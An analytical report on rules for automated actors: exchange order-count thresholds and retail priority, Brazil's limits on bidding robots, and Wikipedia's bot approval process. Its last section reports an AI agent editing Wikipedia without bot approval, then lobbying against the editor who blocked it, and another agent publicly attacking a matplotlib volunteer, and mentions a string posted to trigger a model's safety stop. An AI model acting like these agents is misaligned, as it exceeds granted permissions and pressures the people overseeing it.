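The plan also included higher fees for professionals, but within six months competition led ISE to go back to charging all customers the same execution fees. ISE explained in the Federal Register (2009) that it had been the only exchange with such a category. The higher fees became practical once other exchanges had adopted the category. Interactive Brokers' *Priority of Professional Client Orders* says that professionals now get the same treatment as broker-dealers on both priority and fees.

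### What counts as one order

Other options exchanges copied the threshold over the next few years but disagreed about how to count orders. Brokers often split a large order into pieces to get a better price. The Chicago Board Options Exchange (now Cboe) counted all the pieces as one order so that splitting alone would not make a customer a professional. Its interpretation also covered trading programs that turned a single instruction into orders for many options.

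The exchange later conceded that many traders with sophisticated algorithms were escaping the rule. In its proposal for a stricter count, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Chicago Board Options Exchange, Incorporated; Notice of Filing* (2016), it also complained that exchanges had begun to compete by interpreting the rule differently. An exchange that counted leniently could offer heavy traders a priority they would lose elsewhere. Markets Media reported that some market operators thought these interpretations had weakened the rule.

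The new count took effect in April 2016. If a customer orders 1,000 contracts and the broker's software splits them into four orders of 250, they count as one order, but if the customer enters the four orders herself, they count as four. When one instruction produces orders in several options, or orders both to buy and to sell, each counts separately.

Replacing an order usually counts as placing a new one. The exception for a broker working through a single large order does not cover software that keeps changing an order to follow the best price in the market. A single instruction that changes an order's price 400 times in a day therefore adds 400 to the customer's count. This part of the rule comes closest to identifying automation directly, since people rarely reprice an order hundreds of times a day.

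For packages of five or more options, the exchange first proposed to count each option, called a leg, as a separate order. SpiderRock, a brokerage and investment adviser, objected that ordinary investors were starting to use complicated strategies, or to hire firms that did, without trying to compete with market makers. The exchange raised the threshold to nine legs, and the SEC published its approval in the Federal Register (2016).

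SpiderRock's wider objection still has some force, because an investor with a small account can lose priority over how software carries out a single instruction. The exchange answered that the number of orders matters, not the technology. This at least gives anyone building an AI agent to trade options a reason to limit repricing, since an agent that reprices constantly can lose its owner's place in the queue.

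Brokers count orders and mark each one as coming from an ordinary customer or a professional. For years they had to review accounts only once a quarter, so a trader who passed the threshold in January could keep priority until April unless the exchange noticed sooner. The threshold is still 390, but ISE, now owned by Nasdaq, switched to monthly reviews from July 1, 2026, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq ISE, LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). The rival exchange MIAX (2026) filed to do the same from that date.

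### Retail priority in stocks

Stock exchanges generally rank orders by price and then time, with no preference for individuals. Since November 1, 2019, Cboe EDGX, a US stock exchange, has put individuals' orders ahead of everyone else's at the same price, including orders that arrived earlier. The priority applies to orders that other traders can see, not to fully hidden ones.

EDGX's original proposal did not limit how often a customer could trade. Citadel Securities objected that active professionals could qualify as individuals and repeatedly buy and sell from the front of the queue, and it cited the options rule as a better model. EDGX then adopted the options rule's threshold and applied it to stock orders, and the SEC approved the plan in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (2019).

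EDGX's rule is stricter than the options rule in requiring that an order originate from a natural person and not from "a trading algorithm or any other computerized methodology". That wording was still in force when the SEC issued *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). On its face, it would exclude an AI agent that chose a person's trades, even if the agent traded once a month. The same agent could keep its owner's priority on an options exchange. EDGX's test better fits the purpose of protecting human traders, but it is harder to check because an order looks the same whether a person or a program decided on it.

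EDGX's priority for individuals trading for themselves puts pension funds' orders further back in the queue, along with those of fast traders. The investment manager AJO pointed out that pension funds also invest ordinary people's savings. AJO and the brokerage Themis Trading were also concerned that EDGX labels the priority orders in its data feed, which could help fast traders work out which of the remaining orders come from large institutions. EDGX replied that many individuals' orders carry no label, so an unlabeled order need not be an institution's. This makes the inference less certain but still possible, and AJO was not satisfied.

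### Take-up and waiting times

Brokers for individuals used the new priority. Orders with it made up about 23% of EDGX's trades in the third quarter of 2020, according to a report on Cboe's results call (Basar, 2020, *Cboe Sees Opportunities in Growth Of Retail*). Volume peaked at 417.9 million shares a day in early 2021, when individuals were rushing into stocks such as GameStop, and was about half that a year later.

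The figures on waiting times come from Cboe, which sells the service. *How Retail Priority Benefits End Investors* (2022) reports that in early 2020, priority orders waited an average of 8.9 seconds for their first trade and other individuals' orders waited 9.9 seconds. *Enhanced Execution with Retail Priority* (2022) reports that in 2022 the averages were 0.5 seconds for priority orders and 0.9 seconds for orders without priority. Orders that move to the front would be expected to trade faster. But the comparisons do not adjust for differences in the stocks or prices involved, and the averages leave out orders that never trade.

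No independent study appears to have examined whether priority on EDGX raises the share of individuals' orders that get filled. The options rule seems to have no published results, not even a count of the customers who have lost priority.

Queue priority can help few individual investors' stock orders, because it matters only for orders that wait in the queue. Most individuals' orders trade immediately at the best available price, and brokers send nearly all of those to market makers instead of exchanges. Individuals' limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price, may have to wait, but only 11% of them go to an exchange, according to *Retail Limit Orders* in the Review of Finance.

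### Linking orders to people

Both rules require somebody to know whose order it is. The law requires brokers to know their customers, and the options rule counts a customer's orders across every exchange, according to ISE's *Priority and Professional Customer Orders* (2014). FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, checks compliance for all the options exchanges. Both the options rule and Aquis's ban would be hard to copy where people can open accounts anonymously.

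A trader may still avoid the limit by using several brokers. One who sends 300 orders a day through each of three brokers places 900 in total, but each broker has to review only its own records and finds a customer below the limit. SIFMA, a securities industry association that supported the plan's aim, raised this problem in 2008. ISE admitted that a single broker could not detect it, promised to look for such cases itself, and suggested that trading professionally through several brokers might be impractical. The SEC approved the rule anyway, reasoning that it would still work for customers who didn't split their orders among brokers.

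A trader can also stay below the threshold without hiding anything. ISE chose a monthly average partly to prevent gaming, but an average doesn't limit bursts. In a month with 21 trading days, a program that sends 8,000 orders on one day and none on the others averages only 381 a day, so it keeps its priority even on the day it trades least like a person.

A lower threshold would catch more automated traders. A limit of 50 orders a day would still have been about nine times the daily average of the busiest account in ISE's brokerage data. It would also have taken priority away from the letter-writer with 170 orders a day, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether she typed them herself.

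## Bidding robots in Brazil's public procurement

Brazilian officials also struggled to tell people from programs when suppliers began using bots, known there as robots, to bid for government contracts. They first limited how quickly anyone could bid and later changed how the auctions end.

The federal government buys most of its standard goods and services through reverse auctions on a website called ComprasNet. In a reverse auction, sellers bid and the lowest price wins. Every bidder sees the lowest price so far and can undercut it. Electronic reverse auctions accounted for 95% of the government's competitive purchases of goods and non-consulting services in 2018, worth R$19.3 billion, according to *Auction Length and Prices* (2019), a World Bank study by Oliveira, Fabregas and Fazekas. These auctions are quick because officials check only the winner's paperwork. From 2014 to 2016, half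 of them took 11 days or less, while older methods took months.

### Why a random ending rewards a robot

Until October 2019, each auction had two phases. The buyer set the length of the first, from one to 60 minutes. A computer then drew the length of the second at random, between one second and 30 minutes, and closed the auction without further warning. Bidders could not wait for the last moment to bid because they did not know when it would come. The candle auctions of 17th-century Britain, which ended when the flame went out, were similar.

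In practice suppliers saved their real offers for the random phase, where the typical price cut was 10%, compared with 2% in the first phase. Since the auction was equally likely to end at any moment of that phase, a supplier's chance of winning was roughly the share of the time it held the lowest bid. Suppose a person needs 15 seconds to notice a rival's bid, choose a lower price and type it in, while a robot needs half a second. As long as both are willing to go lower, they take turns in the lead, and the robot's chance of winning is

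person's reply time / (person's reply time + robot's reply time) = 15 / 15.5

or about 97%. The size of the price cuts doesn't appear in the formula. The robot can undercut by a few cents each time, and the person can shake it off only by bidding below the price at which its owner has told it to stop.

*Uso de robôs nos pregões eletrônicos* (Jezini Netto, 2015), a presentation from the federal audit court, gives the bid-by-bid record of one case. A company lowered its price 16 times in about six and a half minutes, from R$1,700,000 to R$1,634,000. Each time, a rival's robot underbid it by less than R$10, nearly always within about a second. According to the court's ruling, quoted in *Mineração de dados abertos* (Souto, 2019), the first company led for 16.5 seconds and the robot for 359 seconds, or 96% of the total. The robot's owner won by R$9.51, although nearly all of the R$66,000 fall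 in price had come from the losing company's bids.

### The audit court's view

Brazil's audit court, the TCU, ruled in 2010 that robots could undermine the equal treatment of bidders that the constitution guarantees in public purchasing. It gave the planning ministry, which ran ComprasNet, 90 days to find a remedy. In 2011 the court found that robots violated the principle, because a supplier bidding by hand could not compete with them.

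The court also expected restraints to save money. A supplier whose robot is almost sure to win needs to offer only slightly less than its rivals, whereas one that might lose has a reason to offer its best price. But this reasoning assumes that robots mostly bid against people. If two suppliers use robots, each has to keep cutting its price to stay in the lead, and slowing the robots down could leave the government with a higher price.

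No law prohibited the robots. A bill introduced in 2011 would have banned them and barred offenders from government contracts for two years, but officials doubted that they could enforce a ban. Jezini Netto ended the presentation by asking how anyone could prove that a bidder was not human. Souto explains that ComprasNet's records do not distinguish typed bids from automated ones, so investigators have to look for suspicious patterns, which a robot can avoid by varying its timing. The court's position later became milder, according to Effecti, a company with a commercial interest in the question. Its guide to bidding robots, *Tudo sobre o Robô de Lances nas licitações* (2024), cites a ruling that found nothing irregular in using one if the supplier follows the auction's rules.

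### Two waiting rules

The ministry's first defense was a CAPTCHA, a test in which the user types distorted letters or numbers to prove they are human. It appeared when a supplier tried to bid again within six seconds. The court considered the CAPTCHA useless or even harmful, because software could read the characters while a person lost time typing them.

Heckert (2015), in *Uso de robôs em pregões eletrônicos*, gives the ministry's account of its response to the robots. In 2011 the ministry asked the officials who run the auctions for ideas. They mostly suggested a minimum time between bids, a minimum price difference, or a final sealed bid after the random ending. The ministry preferred the sealed bid, but its lawyers found no legal basis for it, so it turned to waiting times.

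From January 2012, a supplier had to wait at least 20 seconds after its own last bid before bidding again. From January 2014, all suppliers also had to wait at least three seconds before beating a new lowest bid. ComprasNet automatically rejected bids that came too soon. The 20-second rule is a rate limit on each supplier, while the three-second rule is closer to the speed bumps used in finance. An equal delay on a stock exchange doesn't change who arrives first, but on ComprasNet it could help slower bidders, because the advantage came from time in the lead.

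The table shows the robot's chance of winning against one person under each rule, assuming the robot replies as soon as the rule allows, or after half a second when no rule delays it.

| Rules in force | Person replies in 15 seconds | Person replies in 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% |
| 20-second rule | 75% | 98% |
| 3-second rule | 83% | 89% |
| Both | 75% | 89% |

The 20-second rule helps only people who reply within 20 seconds. If a person takes 25, the robot can answer at once because more than 20 seconds have passed since its last bid. The 3-second rule guarantees the person three seconds in the lead each time, which is still short compared with the 15 or 25 seconds the robot spends in the lead.

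In the auction that Jezini Netto described, only six of the robot's 17 bids came less than 20 seconds after its previous bid, so the 20-second rule would not have delayed most of them. The 3-second rule would have delayed all but one of the 17, but the robot would still have led nearly 90% of the time.

### Coffee prices under the two rules

Menegatti and Lucinda (2024), in *Restrições a robôs em pregões eletrônicos*, tested how the rules affected prices. They collected data on nearly 5,000 auctions for roasted ground coffee from March 2011 to December 2015. Coffee is a fairly uniform product that many agencies buy, which makes prices easier to compare. The control group came from BEC, São Paulo state's purchasing website, which ran similar auctions without the waiting rules.

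Their method, difference-in-differences, compares price changes rather than price levels. If coffee prices rose by 5% on BEC and 12% on ComprasNet after a rule took effect, the rule's estimated effect would be the extra seven percentage points. This estimate is valid only if prices on the two websites would have moved in parallel without the rule. Menegatti and Lucinda also adjusted for the coffee's quality and packaging, the buying agency, the location and the wholesale price.

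While only the 20-second rule applied, ComprasNet's prices were about 5% higher than the comparison predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once the 3-second rule also applied, they were 15% to 17% higher. Menegatti and Lucinda attribute this rise to the 3-second rule and estimate that it cost the government R$7.5 million over 2014 and 2015.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of the 3-second rule. The 16.5% rise compares a period when both the 20-second and 3-second rules applied with 2011, when neither did. Compared with 2012 and 2013, when the 20-second rule was already in force, the rise is closer to 10%. The R$7.5 million is 16.5% of the R$45.4 million that the government spent on the coffee in the sample. That total already includes any overpayment, so even a 16.5% rise would mean an overpayment of about R$6.4 million.

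It is also unclear whether the rules raised prices. Without adjustments, the same comparison shows ComprasNet's prices falling by about 7% relative to BEC's. The fall becomes a rise once the calculation accounts for which agencies were buying. That adjustment is sensible, because a court may buy better coffee than a prison, but the result depends on getting it right. When Menegatti and Lucinda allowed prices on the two websites to follow different long-term trends, the estimate fell to about 4% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

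They reply that the difference in trends was not statistically significant, so allowing for it may have removed part of a real effect. They also tried 131 false starting dates for the rule, and almost none showed an effect. In the São Paulo part of the sample, some dates shortly before the real one did show an effect, possibly because suppliers adjusted their robots as soon as the government published the rule. These checks make a price increase plausible, but its size remains very uncertain.

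Menegatti and Lucinda argue that competition between robots had been driving prices down towards suppliers' costs. In their account, slower replies meant fewer price cuts before the auction's random ending, which could shut out a supplier still willing to go lower. This would explain higher prices, but not why the 20-second rule had so little effect. That rule limited each supplier to three bids a minute. The 3-second rule allows up to 20 new lowest bids a minute across all suppliers, so it lowers the maximum only when at least seven suppliers are bidding as fast as they can. The average coffee auction on ComprasNet had about seven bidders. Menegatti and Lucinda acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that the 3-second rule was more restrictive because it made everyone wait at the same time, which would matter most when several suppliers were competing hard.

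If robots had been driving people away, the rules might have brought some of them back. The study's main estimate is that coffee auctions gained 3.6 bidders once both rules applied. But the number of bidders may already have been rising faster on ComprasNet than on BEC, and allowing for that removes most of the gain. Research on eBay that Menegatti and Lucinda review makes it credible that robots drive people away. New users who lost the lead in the final moments of an auction were 4% to 18% more likely never to bid there again, depending on the estimation method.

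The records do not identify which auctions involved robots, so the estimate is an average, and the effect could be much larger in some auctions and absent in others. Coffee may also be a poor guide to other purchases, such as expensive equipment or services, where suppliers have more reason to invest in a robot and fewer suppliers may compete.

### More time, lower prices

Oliveira and colleagues used much broader data, covering 112 million bids for 0.9 million items from 2015 to 2017, or more than 120 bids per item. After cleaning, about 560,000 auctions remained. A computer set the length of each random phase, so longer auctions should not have differed systematically from shorter ones in any other way. The effect of length is therefore easier to measure than the effect of a rule that started everywhere on the same day.

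Oliveira and colleagues found that making the random phase ten minutes longer lowered prices by about 6%. They also estimated that lengthening the average phase by seven and a half minutes would save 2.8%, or R$540 million a year based on 2018 spending, which implies a smaller effect, closer to 4% for ten minutes. Either way, many auctions were ending while suppliers were still willing to cut their prices. Almost half the auctions with a random phase of 100 seconds or less received no bids during it, compared with about a fifth of those with a random phase of at least 500 seconds.

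The size of the cuts mattered more than the number of bids. Ten more minutes reduced prices by about 7% where suppliers were making large late cuts and by 2% where the cuts were small. Where bids were frequent, at about 17 in the last five minutes, the extra time reduced prices by only 1%. This is consistent with robots repeatedly undercutting each other by a few cents, and it conflicts with the idea that fast robots drive prices down to cost. It is weaker evidence than the effect of auction length, because the computer did not assign the number of bids or the size of the cuts at random.

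Both waiting rules were in force throughout those three years, yet rapid bidding was still a common complaint. Some people bidding by hand said they could hardly get a bid through. Souto looked for signs of robots in the agriculture ministry's 2017 auctions and flagged about 2% of bidders as suspicious, mainly because they submitted so many bids. These bidders had an advantage of more than 5% in winning the items they competed for. This doesn't prove that automation caused the difference, because a supplier that badly wants a contract may also bid often and win often.

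### The new endings

*Decreto Federal 10.024* (2019), a decree from Brazil's presidential office, replaced the old procedure. On October 28, 2019, Serpro, the government's IT company, launched a new version of the purchasing website, which it said would inhibit automated bids. Buyers could now choose between two kinds of auction.

In the "open" kind of auction, bidding lasts ten minutes, but any bid in the last two minutes extends it by two more. The auction ends only when two minutes pass without a bid. A robot can still reply in half a second, but leading at a random moment no longer helps it win. If the company in Jezini Netto's example had been willing to bid below R$1,633,990.49, it would have had two minutes to do so.

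Extending the ending lets bidders prolong the auction with tiny price cuts. Suppose bidders on that contract waited almost two minutes before each bid and cut the price by only R$5. Lowering it by 10% would take about 32,000 bids and more than six weeks. With a minimum cut of 0.5%, it would take about 21 bids and 42 minutes. The decree therefore requires a minimum difference between bids in open auctions. São Paulo already extended auctions after any bid in the last three minutes and required a minimum cut, usually 0.5%.

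The second kind, "open and closed", keeps a random ending of up to ten minutes after the first 15. The lowest bidder and everyone within 10% of its price may then each make one final sealed bid. Reacting quickly doesn't help at this stage because suppliers must choose their prices without seeing the other final offers. The ministry had wanted something close to this in 2011, but its lawyers had found that it lacked a legal basis, which the decree provided.

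Brazil passed a new procurement law in April 2021 (OECD, *Fighting Bid Rigging in Brazil*, 2021). The ministry's 2022 rules under that law keep both kinds of auction and add a third, in which bidders submit sealed offers and those with the best offers go on to open bidding.

### Fixed endings and taking turns

A fixed closing time gives bidders the strongest reason to act at the last moment. eBay uses one, although it also gives every bidder a simple robot that raises their bid automatically up to a maximum they set. Many people still bid in the final seconds, even though in theory they can set their maximum early and stop watching.

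Roth and Ockenfels, whose 2002 comparison Menegatti and Lucinda summarize, explained late bidding on eBay by noting that some buyers raise their limit only after someone outbids them, and a last-second bid leaves them no time to respond. On Amazon's former auction site, bidding continued until ten minutes had passed without a new bid, and late bidding was less common, though still substantial. The two sites differed in other ways, but a later laboratory experiment supported the explanation. Brazil's planning ministry considered giving every supplier the same robot, as eBay does for its bidders, which would have removed the difference in speed between suppliers without slowing anyone down.

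In Ukraine's public purchasing system, ProZorro, suppliers submit sealed prices and then take turns bidding in three rounds. The most expensive supplier goes first, and each turn lasts a couple of minutes. A robot gains nothing by replying in half a second, because nobody can bid out of turn. The last bidder in the final round has the advantage, because it sees all the other prices and can undercut them by the smallest permitted amount. Taking turns can also be slow, since seven suppliers with two minutes each could need 42 minutes for three rounds.

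Brazil came close to something similar in 2012. The ministry proposed rounds in which each supplier would make a single bid. From the third round on, the next round could be the last. The ministry's lawyers objected that this would make the auctions less dynamic and less competitive, and the 3-second rule followed instead.

Changing the ending probably helped suppliers who bid by hand more than slowing the robots had. Under both waiting rules, a robot still had a 75% to 89% chance of beating the person in the earlier example, whereas an extended ending lets that person answer every bid. The new ending probably also lowered prices, because auctions no longer stop while someone is about to make a better offer, but no study appears to have compared prices before and after October 2019. The saving is therefore a prediction based on the effect of longer random phases. Robots remain useful under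 the new rules because a supplier can leave one to watch dozens of auctions at once.

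## Automated editing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain, requires bots to identify themselves and get permission before they start, whereas Brazil's purchasing website had no way to identify which bidders were robots. The English-language edition's bot policy holds bots to a high standard because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

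Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once, so most checking happens afterwards. Volunteers known as patrollers follow a running list of recent changes, and many editors keep a watchlist of pages they care about. A program that makes thousands of edits can fill both lists and make other changes hard to find.

### One bot's route to approval

Suppose an editor named Maya wants to run a bot that adds dates to "citation needed" tags, which mark claims that lack a source. The dates let volunteers find the oldest unsourced claims. She first creates a separate account with a name ending in "Bot", so that nobody mistakes its edits for a person's. She must name her own account prominently on the bot's page and repair any damage the bot does.

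She then applies to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience. Her request states exactly what the bot will do, how fast and how often it will run, and whether it will run without supervision. She has to show that the task is harmless and useful, that it won't waste server resources, and that other editors agree it should happen.

Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, because a program can't anticipate every case in which an odd spelling is right. They also usually may not make cosmetic edits, which change a page's underlying text without changing what readers see. According to the policy, such edits clutter watchlists and aren't worth the time people spend reviewing them.

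If the request looks sound, a member of the group usually allows a short trial, and Maya checks the results. A short trial catches common faults much better than rare ones. If 5% of the bot's edits contain an error, a trial of 50 edits has a 92% chance of revealing at least one. If 1% do, the chance is only 39%, and the next 10,000 edits will contain about 100 errors. Some operators test far more edits. *The Farmbrough amendment request* (Neotarf, 2013) describes how Rich Farmbrough, one of Wikipedia's most prolific editors, checked more than 3,000 edits by hand over six or seven weeks before submitting one task for approval. A sample that large has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one edit in a thousand.

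Once the group approves the task, an editor who can assign account rights gives Maya's bot a "bot flag". The flag hides the bot's edits from the default view of recent changes. This spares patrollers thousands of routine entries, but fewer people will notice a mistake, so it makes sense to do most of the checking beforehand.

Approval covers a single task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. Approval lapses if the bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving license, which doesn't entitle the holder to drive at 200 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

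### How fast a bot may edit

The May 2024 version of English Wikipedia's bot policy sets a norm of at most 20 edits a minute unless the Bot Approvals Group explicitly approves more. An older policy on Meta-Wiki, the website where volunteers coordinate Wikipedia and its sister projects, limits flagged bots to 12 edits a minute, or 3 during busy hours. Each language edition can adopt its own rules, so the Meta-Wiki figures don't apply to English Wikipedia.

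Even these limits allow more edits than volunteers could check one by one. A bot running nonstop at 20 edits a minute makes 28,800 a day. If each takes half a minute to check, ten people would have to work around the clock to keep up. The limit is more useful for containing mistakes. If somebody notices a fault after ten minutes, the bot has damaged at most 200 pages.

Under the policy, bots on trial, and approved bots doing anything but the most urgent work, should run slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary. Renaming categories, for example, is less urgent than reversing vandalism. Bots without a flag should edit more slowly than those with one, because their edits appear in people's watchlists.

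A setting called maxlag lets bots back off automatically when Wikipedia's servers are busy. Wikipedia keeps several copies of its database, and under heavy load the copies fall behind the original. With each request, a bot can send the longest lag it will accept, such as five seconds. If the copies are further behind than that, the server refuses the request, and the bot waits before trying again. The bot can therefore work quickly in quiet periods without anyone setting a timetable.

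Maxlag paces bots according to the load on Wikipedia's servers. A bot can comply with it and still make more edits than volunteer patrollers can check, and the policy has no equivalent setting for their backlog.

### Giving way on a page, and stopping

Some features let people keep bots off particular pages. Farmbrough created a template called "nobots", and bots that recognize it skip any page that has it. An editor can post an "in use" notice during a long rewrite, and a cleanup bot that respects the notice stays away until the editor finishes. The bot may ignore the notice once two hours have passed since the last edit, so a forgotten notice doesn't block it forever.

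A bot that honors an "in use" notice defers to the person editing the page. Without the notice, a bot could save a trivial correction while somebody was still typing, and that person would have to reconcile the two versions. The bot loses almost nothing by waiting two hours. However, the policy only suggests that operators support these notices.

Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and some check a particular page for instructions before continuing. If a bot has no stop button, or the matter is urgent, editors can ask an administrator to block the account. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits even when others can control it.

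### Winning by volume

Approval is meant to settle whether other editors want a change before a bot makes it thousands of times. An editor who skips approval can gain an advantage through speed, because the change may be on thousands of pages before anyone objects, and the objectors then have to reverse it page by page.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that rules on serious disputes between editors, has a principle against imposing disputed changes as a fait accompli. Editors who make many similar edits and know that others dispute them should try to settle the matter through discussion. They may not use repetition or volume to exhaust their opponents' ability to contest the change. The principle applies equally whether a few people make many edits or many people make a few each.

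Wikipedia's "Fait accompli" talk page (2011) traces the wording to two of the committee's cases, one of which arose from a fight among editors over whether a date in an article should link to a page about that date. The committee ruled on the editors' behavior rather than on whether dates should be linked. It stopped mass removal of the links until the community had approved a process, and required bots removing them to operate as the Bot Approvals Group had approved. It also sanctioned 21 editors, with penalties ranging from warnings to site bans, according to the *Arbitration report* (2009) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

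An earlier case involved similar conduct but was not about bots. An editor, TTN, had long been in conflict over articles about television episodes and characters. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008) records that the committee barred TTN from requesting that such articles be merged, redirected or deleted, and told everyone involved to work out a generally accepted approach. After the restrictions ended, another editor asked the committee to extend them, complaining in Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment/Archive 23* that TTN was again merging articles wholesale without discussion.

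The principle has little formal standing outside such cases. In March 2011 one editor posted it as a guideline, and another downgraded it to an essay, a page of non-binding advice, because the general editing policy already covered the point.

The bot policy has a similarly broad binding rule. Editors must stop or risk a block if their rapid or large-scale edits go against consensus or contain errors that an attentive person wouldn't make, whether they use a bot, use a script or type the edits themselves. Under the policy, editing quickly is not disruptive in itself. It also requires approval for creating articles on a large scale, with or without a bot. Editors never agreed on an exact threshold, but no one opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50".

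These rules depend on the burden that edits place on other people, which is visible in each page's public record. Nobody has to prove that a program was involved, so the rules avoid the problem that defeated Brazil's proposed ban on bidding robots.

### The ban on Rich Farmbrough's automation

The committee departed from that approach in a dispute with Farmbrough, and had to decide what counted as automation. In 2010, editors objected to changes in the general cleanup done by Farmbrough's bot. Farmbrough agreed to undo the changes, but complaints continued for two years. One observer described a war between "dwarves", who think hard about the content of each edit, and "gnomes", who make large numbers of small formatting changes. Only a small fraction of Farmbrough's edits contained errors, but there were so many edits that the errors took up an enormous amount of the dwarves' time.

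In 2012, the committee prohibited Farmbrough from using "any automation whatsoever", and later required Farmbrough to type every change into the editing window. It also said that edits that reasonably appeared automated would count as automated. In March 2013, less than 13 hours after a complaint, an administrator decided that one set of edits had broken the ban and blocked Farmbrough for a year.

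The administrator reasoned that find-and-replace is automation because it has the effect of many keystrokes. Critics replied that the same is true of copying and pasting, and Farmbrough added the caps-lock key. Another editor argued that the mistakes showed that the edits were automated. Opening quotation marks had disappeared throughout the text, but many of the closing ones remained. A person deleting quotation marks by hand would remove both, but a badly written batch replacement could miss one.

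The more important disagreement was over whether to forbid useful edits along with harmful ones. Farmbrough thought the only question should be whether an edit helped the encyclopedia. T. Canens, one of the arbitrators, answered that with so many edits, banning only the bad ones would be impractical. This is a strong argument, since somebody would have to check every edit to find the bad ones, and the ban was supposed to prevent that work. But it supports a limit on volume better than a ban on find-and-replace, which can save typing within a single article without creating much extra work.

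Several readers called Neotarf's article too favorable to Farmbrough, and a former arbitrator said Farmbrough had knowingly broken the ban several times. One editor said people were afraid to start bots because a mistake might get them banned, but another saw no such danger, given how many chances Farmbrough had received.

### Do approved bots fight each other?

Wikipedia approves bots one at a time, so two approved bots could still undo each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues tested for this in *Even good bots fight* (2017), using ten years of edits from 13 language editions. They counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of a page. Over the decade, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each person reverted other people an average of three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia, and some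 exchanges of reverts went on for years.

The comparison partly reflects how much more bots edit than people do. A bot that makes a million edits will have more of them reverted than a person who makes ten, even if each edit is less likely to be disputed. The bigger problem is that a revert doesn't always mean that editors disagree.

Geiger and Halfaker made this criticism in a reply the same year, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They examined the bots' activity and found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, if editors rename an article from A to B and later change their minds, one bot updates old links to point to B, and another later points them back to A. The second bot has reverted the first, but both have worked as intended. Bots also removed huge numbers of links between language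 editions that other bots had added, because Wikipedia had moved those links to a central database.

Geiger and Halfaker found only a few real conflicts. Their explanation is more convincing because it draws on the content of the edits as well as a count. It suggests that rules requiring approval and named operators kept most bots from working against one another, although there is no similar Wikipedia without those rules for comparison.

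### An unapproved agent at human speed

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages about AI safety and forecasting. It belonged to an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. The agent also created several articles. A post on its blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, lists Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.

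The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the episode, reports that patrollers recognized the writing as machine-generated and flagged it on March 6. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety stop in Claude models, and the agent went silent. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* reports that another editor, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account because it lacked bot approval.

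Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent used that page to ask what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named the person it said was its operator. Somebody posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. One of the editors later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime.

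The agent next posted a complaint about that editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked others to take it to the administrators. It then lost access to the discussion page as well. It posted more complaints on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent had recently gone further, publishing an attack on a volunteer for the software project matplotlib who had rejected the agent's code.

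It is unclear how much of the protest was the agent's own doing. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing. The agent chose the articles, and nobody approved its changes before they went live.

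Jacobs called the block an overreaction, but the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had edited at scale without applying for approval, and called the block "fair".

### The March 2026 guideline

On March 20, two weeks after patrollers flagged TomWikiAssist, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article text. It has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help with translation. The previous guideline had banned only generating new articles from scratch.

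Support was overwhelming, though reports disagree about the count. Gadget Review gives the vote as 40 to 2 (about 95% support), while *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026), from Notabilias, a company that advises people on Wikipedia submissions, gives 44 to 2 (about 96%). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors.

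The guideline reserves writing article text for people but leaves room for models to help in other ways, such as looking for mistakes. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a demonstration in which the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 look for errors in each day's featured article. GPT-5 suggested 56 possible errors over a month, or about two a day, which a person has time to check.

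Editors had already made it easier to remove machine-written pages. A 2025 rule lets administrators delete a new page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that no person reviewed it, such as references that don't exist or leftover remarks from a chatbot to its user. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who justified the rule by saying that bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". The rule reduces the time editors spend on each bad page but does nothing about pages whose faults take longer to find.

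### Speed, quality and permission

Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can, even one who uses a language model. That is true of agents in general, but it doesn't describe TomWikiAssist very well. The Wikipedian reported that the agent kept to a human pace and volume, and that no existing rule was designed to catch an agent that did so.

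A speed limit wouldn't have caught it either. An agent that made one edit every ten minutes would use less than 1% of the rate allowed to approved bots, but it would make 144 edits a day. If each edit took two minutes to check, a volunteer would need nearly five hours a day to check them all. The rule on bot-like editing might apply, but only after other editors had found errors or a lack of consensus.

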